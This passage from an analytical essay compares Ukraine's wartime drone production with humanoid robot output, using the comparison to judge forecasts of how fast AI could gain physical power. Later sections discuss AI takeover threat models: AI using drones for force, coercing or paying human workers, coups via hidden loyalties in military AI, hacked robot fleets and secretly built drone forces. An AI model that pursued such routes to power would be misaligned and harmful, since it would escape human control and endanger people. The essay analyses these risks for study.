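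The drone range based on past surges probably counts the war's effect twice. One can reproduce it by extending the 2022–2025 trend to the end of 2027, which gives about 26 million drones a year, and then multiplying the growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2 for three years. But that trend already includes the wartime surge. Applying the same acceleration to the pre-war multiplier of 1.11 gives about 100 to 390 million. This range is close to the estimates based on parts, so the correction doesn't undermine the study's view of what is achievable.

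More importantly, the scenario starts with robots that can already do most manual work. Wartime drone production did not depend on such a breakthrough, because FPV drones were useful from the start with a human pilot. The projections therefore estimate how fast production could grow once capable robots exist, but not when they will exist.

### What a year of drones amounts to

Comparing the number of drones with the number of humanoids makes the drone industry look enormous. Other measures give a different picture:

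| Measure, 2025 | Ukrainian drones | Humanoids worldwide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 million | 16,000 | 250 to 1 |
| Motors | 16 million | 320,000–640,000 | 25–50 to 1 |
| Value | $6.3 billion | about $500 million | 13 to 1 |
| Possible hours of work in a year | 1.3 million | 32 million | 1 to 24 |

The motor count assumes four motors per drone and one for each of a humanoid's 20 to 40 gearboxes. Drone and humanoid motors aren't equivalent, because a humanoid's joint needs much finer control than a propeller.

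The value of humanoids is a rough estimate based on AgiBot, the largest maker. AgiBot had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That comes to about $31,000 per robot. The revenue may include other products and services, so the average price is probably lower, and the drone industry's lead in value may be somewhat larger than 13 to 1.

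The last row is the most speculative because it assumes that every drone is an FPV drone that flies once, for 20 minutes, and that every humanoid works 2,000 hours a year, about as long as a full-time employee. Many drones fly more than once, and few of today's humanoids work close to full time. But if each humanoid ran for just 83 hours a year, the two fleets would operate for the same total number of hours. Short-lived drones add very little to the physical work machines could take over, even if factories make millions of them.

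### Humanoid production in 2026

Humanoid output has kept growing quickly since the Epoch AI study. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, and expected over 50,000 for the whole year. *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total of more than 38,000 in nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

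These counts are no more consistent than the wartime ones. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one firm's estimate of 19,100 humanoids worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a report presented at a robotics conference in Beijing that put China's shipments above 40,000. Some counts may include two-armed robots on wheels, and industry bodies have an interest in large numbers. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a total of 16,000, while Fortune (2026) cites a figure of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Because totals differ this much between sources, growth rates are meaningful only within one firm's series.

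Forecasts have lagged behind the growth in humanoid shipments. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. If China kept its 2025 world market share of 85%, its makers had already shipped about 32,000 by September. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Growth from 50,000 in 2026 to that level would require a doubling every 14 months, half the current pace.

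If output continued to triple each year, it would reach the current gearbox limit in 2028 or 2029. For now, the main limit is what the robots can do. Entertainment, research and the production of training data still accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. DIGITIMES reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

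Sales of other civilian robots grew more slowly. IFR reports that sales of professional service robots, which include delivery and cleaning machines, rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000. About 117,000 of them moved goods. These robots already do useful work, and their sales double roughly every three years.

### What an army accepts and a customer refuses

Civilian robots have to meet much higher standards than wartime drones before anyone will buy them in large numbers. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gives the example of Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches. Lee saw these wheeled boxes driving at four miles an hour at George Mason University six years before the debate. They worked so well that Lee wrote that such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still far from everywhere.

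Lee isn't sure why, but doubts that the hardware needed any major breakthrough. The likely causes are the engineering required to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the people needed to maintain them, and the small profit on each delivery. The cost of one completed job shows how these work together:

cost per job = price of the machine / jobs it completes + labour and repairs per job

Suppose a delivery robot costs $5,000 and its owner can put $1 from each delivery fee toward that price. The robot has to make 5,000 deliveries to pay for itself, or 10 a day for 500 days. If it also breaks down once a week and each repair costs $200, repairs add almost $3 to the cost of each delivery. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how a robot that works well in a demonstration can still lose money.

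An FPV drone doesn't have to survive its first mission. In the Donbas team's record described earlier, about 32 of every 100 drones delivered hit their target and exploded. At $400 each, that is $1,250 in drones per successful strike. An army at war will pay this to destroy a vehicle or to avoid sending soldiers.

Civilian operators also have more to lose when a machine fails. When a drone attack misses, the military usually loses little more than the drone, but a delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair user, or a humanoid that falls on someone, can bring lawsuits and lead regulators to ban the whole fleet. Lee points out that the driverless taxi company Waymo had software that handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

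The army is also willing to pay a pilot, because the drone keeps the pilot out of the most dangerous area. A delivery company that needs a remote driver for every robot saves little compared with hiring couriers. Drone makers could therefore sell millions of machines before they had solved autonomy, while makers of civilian robots usually have to solve it first.

But lunch delivery may be an unusually hard market. In the same debate, the moderator Clara Collier argued that there is much more incentive to automate chip factories than sidewalk deliveries. Cotra expects AI companies' demand for chips to make automating them profitable. Lee replied that these factories have probably automated most routine tasks already and still need experts when a machine breaks. If Cotra is right, some civilian buyers would accept expensive robots and frequent repairs, much as armies do.

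Civilian demand could also become far larger than military demand. Ukraine spends about 40% of its economic output on its military, according to Just Security, but its whole economy is small compared with the world's spending on manual labour. A civilian market doesn't disappear when a war ends, so manufacturers have more reason to invest in gearbox plants and other factories that take years to pay off.

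### The United States as a test case

Military demand is not enough to create mass production of small drones. The United States has the world's largest defence budget and a large engineering workforce, but a 2025 estimate cited in the Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* put its capacity at 100,000 drones a year. That is about one-eightieth of Ukraine's capacity for FPV drones alone in early 2026.

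The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Pentagon spent little on small drones until recently. Senator Wicker, in *Ending China's drone dominance with a made-in-America revival*, writes that the military had rarely spent more than $100 million a year on them before Congress provided $2.5 billion. More than $1 billion of this goes to the Drone Dominance Program, which buys FPV drones through four rounds of competition called Gauntlets. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, twelve companies would make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each between February and July 2026. By the last round, five companies would make 150,000 at $2,300 each.

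The total of more than 300,000 drones covers two years, so it amounts to roughly 150,000 a year. The programme's actual progress has been slower than planned:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | the Pentagon names 11 winners of the first round |
| June 2026 | it accepts the first batch and ships nearly 2,000 more drones |
| August 2026 | shortages of components slow deliveries by the first winners |
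| September 2026 | it plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners |
| February 2027 | it expects to have ordered just under 200,000 drones in all |

*DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) gives the June figures, and *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) describes the shortages. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the September plan. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, gave Reuters the figure for February in July, according to *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (Stone, 2026).

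Announcements about other US drones can give an inflated impression of how many were delivered. In November the Pentagon said one of its units had delivered more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to US forces in the Middle East that year. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

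Metz expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million FPV drones in 2026, at least 30 times as many as the US programme will have ordered by February. Much of this gap comes from price. 6.5 million Ukrainian drones at $500 each would cost $3.25 billion, while 200,000 American drones at the first round's planned price of $5,000 would cost $1 billion. Ukraine would spend about three times as much for more than 30 times as many drones. The price difference should shrink as American prices fall in later rounds.

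Rules on Chinese parts help explain the high price. Metz told Reuters that the vast majority of drones in an earlier phase probably contained Chinese motors. For the second round, the Pentagon banned Chinese-made brushless motors and battery packs, and in July it set a goal of a "wholly domestic" supply chain. It is therefore trying to build parts and assembly industries at the same time, whereas Ukraine avoided having to do both by importing parts.

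The number of parts is small by Chinese standards. Two hundred thousand drones need 800,000 motors, which the Chinese factory Yakovenko tried to buy could make in eight months. American companies struggled to get enough components for far fewer drones, because money and a military customer did not quickly make up for the missing suppliers.

The test isn't conclusive, because the United States also lacked Ukraine's urgency. It could reject Chinese motors and wait for domestic ones, while a Ukrainian brigade needed drones within the week. In an actual war, the US government might drop the restrictions or spend many times more. Metz thinks the first 200,000 drones are the hardest and sees no reason why American industry shouldn't eventually rival Ukraine's. The Pentagon also requires Ukrainian competitors to manufacture in the United States if they want future orders. This would bring in experience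 with drone design and assembly, but the new factories would still need non-Chinese motors.

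## Whether weapons could give AI physical power before civilian robots do

Armies buy machines that miss more often than they hit, while most civilian customers want robots that almost never fail. The first large fleets of machines under AI control could therefore be weapons. They would add to AI's force, its ability to kill people, destroy things or frighten people into obeying. Drones contribute almost nothing to a different kind of physical power, self-sufficiency, which is the ability to run mines, factories, power plants and chip plants without people.

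Nobody has seen an AI system gain either kind of power for itself, so the evidence consists of arguments and forecasts. Researchers can test some of their assumptions against records from the drone war.

### Force and self-sufficiency

In a January 2026 blog post, Cotra defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. FPV drones can do none of the work this would require, which includes repairing power plants and buildings, mining quartz pure enough for chips, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto the wafers, building new data centres, and securing new sources of power and materials as old ones ran out.

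Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, also keeps the two kinds of power apart. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a project on how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
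- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without human support

According to a summary of the RAND report in The Sociable, AI could act on the physical world through either human helpers or generally capable robots. A drone that can only fly and strike is not generally capable.

Taking power, however, requires less than causing human extinction. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They would keep their workforce by ruling over people, but would soon lose their electricity if they killed everyone before they could look after themselves.

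The two kinds of power now require very different numbers of people. Building 10 million drones a year takes roughly 17,000 to 42,000 assembly workers, and flying them takes perhaps 16,000 to 24,000 crew members. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If so, replacing them all would mean automating hundreds of times as many jobs as there are in assembling and flying Ukraine's drones. The comparison still overstates a drone army's independence because it leaves out the people who supply its motors, magnets, chips and electricity, many of whom AI also needs.

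### The case that weapons come first

States put more weight on speed when they feel threatened. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought, which works on the effects of advanced AI, predicts that armies will be cautious about full automation. But it argues that military competition could still push them to deploy AI systems without enough safeguards, especially during a war.

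Ukraine's experience supports this only in part. Jamming sped up the spread of terminal guidance, but armies under pressure adopt what works soonest, which isn't always autonomy. After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukraine still officially keeps a person in charge of each attack, and its National Guard relies mainly on fibre-optic drones.

Destroying things also takes less dexterity than repairing them. A drone can damage a power station by crashing into it, but repairing the damage requires finding the fault, fetching heavy parts, fitting them and testing the result. Lee wrote in an earlier article for Understanding AI that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

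Software can also improve weapons already in use, as terminal guidance has shown. The short lives of FPV drones help upgrades spread. If drones last 30 days on average, a module that factories fit to every new drone will be in most of the stock within a month or two. Civilian robots that last ten years would keep their old cameras and computers much longer unless their owners paid to refit them.

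In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warns that millions or billions of armed drones could be controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated by an even more powerful system. Such a force might defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Amodei cites the war in Ukraine as a sign that drone warfare has already arrived, though without full autonomy and at a tiny fraction of the possible scale.

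Today's cheap drones fall far short of the force described in Amodei's essay. At 20 minutes a flight, following one person around the clock would take 72 flights a day. Following everyone in a country of 30 million would take more than 2 billion, over 100,000 times the number of strike missions Ukraine flies daily. A government could watch people far more cheaply through their phones and fixed cameras, and use drones only against those it wanted to attack. Amodei lists AI surveillance as a separate danger, but combining it with targeted drone attacks is more realistic than a drone for every citizen.

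### Fewer people between an order and an attack

Today even dictators need other people to use force for them. Forethought points out that soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and that established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove this protection. A small group could exploit them in four ways:

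- A head of state or general could get the army to deploy robots that put one person's orders above the law.
- An AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into military systems.
- Attackers could hack many robots at once, disabling some and taking over others.
- An official or company could use AI to build a new robot force in secret.

A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Amodei similarly fears too few "fingers on the button", where one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

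Small teams can already do a lot with drones. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in half a day and carried out 30 other strikes. *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, a Noahpinion article by the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes a press report that the NATO troops walked around in the open and made no attempt to hide their tents. Troops with experience of drones would have been much harder to hit, but a government facing a coup might have to rely on troops as unprepared as these.

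One person may soon be able to control many more drones. According to DroneXL (2026), China's army showed a single operator controlling 200 drones early that year. In Ukraine an FPV drone needs at least a pilot and a navigator, so if this worked in combat, one person could control as many drones in the air as at least 400 people do now. Other people would still have to charge, load and launch the drones. So far drones have reduced the number of soldiers a commander needs, but a commander who gives an illegal order still has to find crews willing to carry it out.

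The war also gives some evidence about building a force in secret. Ukrainians have assembled drones in garages, which shows that assembly can take place almost anywhere. Large purchases are harder to hide, and Russia's motor imports appeared in trade records. But one of Forethought's scenarios involves only thousands of small drones patrolling a capital, and a force of that size would leave much less of a trace. The number of drones a country can make hardly matters in this scenario, because small drone forces were already affordable in 2022. The new element would be AI that could design, build and operate the drones without people who might report the plot.

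### Limits of an AI with drones but no industry

A drone force soon runs out of drones without its suppliers. A typical Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month, so a stockpile of 10,000 would last it about four months. During that time, people would still have to charge the batteries, prepare the drones and carry them to launch sites.

However, AI might be able to solve a shortage of pilots. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AI could win a conflict with humanity even if it started without bodies. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level intellectual skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. AI systems could also earn money, recruit people and remotely operate robots and military equipment. If they already operated many drones, they might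 fairly easily defend a piece of territory where they could run servers and factories.

The essay assumes that AI systems would work together to try to overthrow humanity, and examines only whether they could succeed. Ukrainian experience supports the idea that a small drone force can defend territory, since about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front. But they need a steady supply of new drones, so AI would need factories and suppliers nearly as soon as it held territory.

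Jamming would also be a problem for AI pilots running in a data centre because, like human pilots, they would need a link to each drone. Onboard software avoids this problem, but Amodei's scenario requires powerful AI on the drone, and nothing the two armies have mass-produced comes close to that.

Governments own most military drones, and any government under attack would use its drones to fight back. Amodei argues, however, that such defences would work only if the defender had comparably powerful AI, and that a leading country might use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a balance of power between governments won't help if the AI systems on every side cooperate against people.

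Technical advantages in the drone war have often lasted only weeks, which suggests that a better drone design alone wouldn't bring lasting control. But Russia and Ukraine buy parts from the same Chinese factories and have comparable engineers, so their war doesn't show what would happen if one side had vastly better AI.

AI might also prefer other means of force. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI builds factories and solar panels across prairies and ice caps before it kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. Drones only hunt down the few survivors. The robot economy comes before the use of force. The scenario shows that some people who take AI takeover very seriously don't see drones as the decisive step, but it isn't evidence that events would happen in this order.

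Force also works poorly against people the attacker depends on. An AI that threatened to destroy the power grid would be threatening its own electricity supply. If it killed the technicians at a chip plant, it might have nobody to replace them. As long as AI needs skilled people, they can bargain, strike or quietly do bad work. Forethought expects strikes to lose their effect once AI can replace the strikers, but drones don't make that happen any sooner.

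### Human workers as AI's hands

AI could get around its lack of robots by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces. In the debate, Lee agrees that a society where AI made all the important decisions and people carried them out this way could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. But Lee hopes and expects that people would refuse to live that way.

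The two disagree about how many workers this would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with people handling the remaining tasks, and asks whether a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, at one point suggesting tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. If AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the work robots can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

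How useful drones would be for coercion depends on how many human workers are still needed. A few thousand workers could live near a handful of sites, and a modest drone force could stop them from leaving. Tens of millions of workers in mines, ports and power stations on every continent would be much harder to guard. FPV drones have a short range, so each site would need its own crews and supplies. Drones would therefore matter most after civilian robots had taken over nearly all the work.

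AI might not need coercion, because it could pay people. In Ukraine, government orders for drones were enough to attract hundreds of companies, and volunteers assembled drones at home without pay. People can assemble a product from standard parts without knowing its purpose. Hired workers would probably be cheaper and more reliable than coerced ones, and an AI that employed them would need weapons mainly if a government tried to stop it.

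### Whether military spending helps civilian robots

Weapons could also contribute indirectly to self-sufficiency if military orders made parts and software cheaper for civilian robots, but there is little evidence for this. The clearest examples are of civilian industry helping the military. Smith points out that drones use lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth motors, which China makes at scale largely because it also dominates the production of electric cars and consumer electronics. A country whose army is the main peacetime buyer of these parts will struggle to keep up.

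Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told Smith that China could make 4 billion FPV drones. That is 250 times as many drones of all types as the whole world made in 2025, so the figure is better read as emphasizing China's advantage than as an estimate. But he is right that a large civilian industry can quickly switch to making weapons.

Military demand has become large enough to affect suppliers of small motors. But it doesn't help expand the supply of the precision gearboxes that Denain and Rivière expect to limit humanoid production first, because small drones don't use them. Drones and humanoids both use batteries, cameras and small computers, but civilian products already use these in such large numbers that the extra military orders probably make little difference to their price.

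Large military orders can also make parts more expensive. The price of optical fibre, for example, rose sharply as both armies switched to fibre-optic drones. A civilian company that needed the same fibre would have paid more, at least until fibre makers expanded.

Ground robots are a more promising source of spillover because they have to carry loads and survive many trips. Software that follows a supply route through mud without satellite navigation might also help on farms, in mines or on building sites. But Ukraine had ordered only about 22,000 ground robots by late August 2026, too few to transform the market for parts, and much of the targeting software would be useless to a delivery company. The most likely benefit would come from engineers who take civilian jobs after the war, having repaired and redesigned thousands of machines at the front, though nobody can measure this effect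 yet.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

Cotra's ten-year forecast runs to early 2036, and Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Cotra assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time. Cotra also allows for superintelligent AI developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, a path that needs no large robots and to which drones are irrelevant.

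Much of the disagreement about civilian robots is over whether their bodies or their software limit them more. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem and that thousands of usable humanoid bodies would already be available for better AI to control. Lee argues that robot hands lack the fine touch of human hands, and that a prototype that needs repair after a few days is far from matching a human body, which can work for decades.

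Cheap guidance modules support Cotra's general point, because they gave existing drones a useful new skill without a new body. But steering towards a truck takes far less control than picking up an egg or connecting a cable. Robots that practise physical tasks by themselves may provide more relevant evidence. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that lets robots run their own cycle of experiments, much as AI agents do with code. If this approach works well with today's robot hands, it will strengthen Cotra's case much more than the drone boom does.

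Cotra and Lee partly agree about mass production. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone accepted that robots had good enough bodies and output was doubling every year. Lee replied that manufacturing growth and falling costs are quite predictable once they have begun, but that nobody can predict when robots will become easy enough to repair. Ukraine's drone production supports Lee's point about manufacturing, and the breakdowns of its ground robots suggest that Lee is right to worry about repair.

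The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will require no attention. FPV drones are a partial counterexample, since production reached millions within three years. But the supply chain already existed, and soldiers provided much of the customer support by rebuilding drones after delivery.

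Lee also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and thinks smarter AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

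Drone makers learned quickly by trial and error, but their experiments were cheap and they got results from the front within days, whereas a failed experiment in a chip plant can cost far more and take much longer. Russian companies also bought complete Chinese production lines to make more motors, which suggests that moving a working factory can be easier than recreating one, even for a simple part. This supports Lee slightly, although speed and money could explain the purchases just as well.

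Once AI can do every job in its own supply chain, Cotra expects the industry to adopt it within a couple of years, because AI companies already automate as much as they can. The spread of terminal guidance in drones is mixed evidence for this. Mass production began quickly, but Azhnyuk's forecast that most front-line drones would have terminal guidance by about June 2026 was probably too optimistic, even though the module was cheap and the buyers were fighting for survival.

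The drone record should not change either forecast much. It weakens Lee's general rule that things in the physical world take longer than people think, at least for simple machines with ready-made parts. But it fits Lee's expectation that robots and people will keep working together for a long time, since every drone in Ukraine still depends on people to maintain and launch it.

Both forecasters named better indicators than drone production. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids and the number of people AI still depends on. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign of having been too pessimistic. By Lee's test, the tripling of humanoid shipments in 2026 matters more than the millions of drones, though few of those humanoids do ordinary work yet.

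### A billion robots a year from car factories

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated that the world could make a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years, by converting car factories. The estimate starts from the weight of what those factories produce:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if factories could convert half of that car-making capacity to robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd assumes that robots can replace people in many physical jobs, so demand is practically unlimited. At that scale, each robot might cost $10,000 or less and run for under a dollar an hour.

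Todd presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks manufacturing experts to correct it. One reader replied that materials limit production far more often than factories do, and that machines with many precise joints are more like medical robots than cars. The reader thought going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. Todd's own figure for growth without car factories is similar, at about 17 years to go from 10,000 robots to a billion if output doubles every year.

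Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thought Todd's figure was reasonable even without help from superintelligent AI. He guessed that if everyone believed humanoids were the key to winning a war, output might grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. With superintelligence directing the work, the same increase could take about one year. According to the interview summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the reasoning is that AI limited by its lack of physical reach would put its resources into robotics, convert car factories and create a robot economy within months.

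Ukraine's drone output really did grow tenfold a year for three years, from a starting point close to Todd's:

| Product | Start | End | Years | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, Todd's estimate | 10,000 | 1 billion | 5 | 10 |
| Ukrainian drones, 2022–2025 | about 4,000 | 4 million | 3 | 10 |
| Ukrainian drones, 2023–2025 | 800,000 | 4 million | 2 | 2.2 |
| Humanoids, 2025–2026 | 16,000 | about 54,000 | 1 | 3.4 |

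The match with Todd's scenario is misleading, because Ukraine's average tenfold growth depends on the tiny output of 2022 and on parts from a much larger Chinese industry. Todd's scenario needs tenfold growth to continue from 10 million robots to 100 million and then to a billion, with no larger industry to buy parts from.

A billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary gearboxes a year, about 2,000 times current production. The top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030 is only a 30-fold increase. Robots with fewer joints or a different kind of gearing would need fewer of these gearboxes, but hardly few enough to make up the difference.

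The drone record therefore makes Todd's five-year figure less plausible if people run the expansion. It provides little evidence about whether car plants can make robots, because Ukraine's drone makers mostly set up new workshops. It also doesn't test Kokotajlo's faster forecast, which depends on what superintelligent AI could do about shortages of parts, something no war has shown.

### Robots that build robots

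Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the group calls a rough research note, describes a later period in which robots build more robots. The group expects this growth to happen in three stages, beginning after AI has started to speed up AI research.

AI first directs human workers. It follows each task through cameras and microphones and gives advice, and it also improves the planning of whole factories. Forethought estimates that better individual work could double output, better-run organisations could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. Robots then gradually replace the workers until factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. In the last stage, extremely small machines do the building and might double their numbers within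 days or weeks.

Forethought estimates a doubling time of about one year at the start of the robot-factory stage. One of its two methods starts from US manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to roughly half the value of its buildings and machines, so reproducing them would take about two years. Forethought thinks abundant AI labour would make the factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less.

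The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's speed could do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories and the extra cost of rapid construction raises this to between one and two years, though free AI planning might lower it to about one year. Both methods assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

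Forethought's doubling time of one year is similar to Ukraine's recent drone growth, but it refers to the number of robots in existence, while Ukraine's figures are for annual output, most of which the army soon loses. More importantly, drones don't help produce more drones. People assemble them and make their parts, so the growth depends on money and workers and would stop if either ran out.

The war provides a little more evidence about AI directing human workers. Volunteers successfully built drones at home, which makes it more plausible that people could do unfamiliar physical work quickly if AI guided them through each step. This doesn't support a tenfold gain in output across the economy, because few jobs are as easy to learn as assembling an FPV drone.

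The one-year doubling time remains untested. A better test would be a factory where robots did most of the work of building other robots, including their motors and gearboxes, and where the owners could measure how much human labour was still needed.
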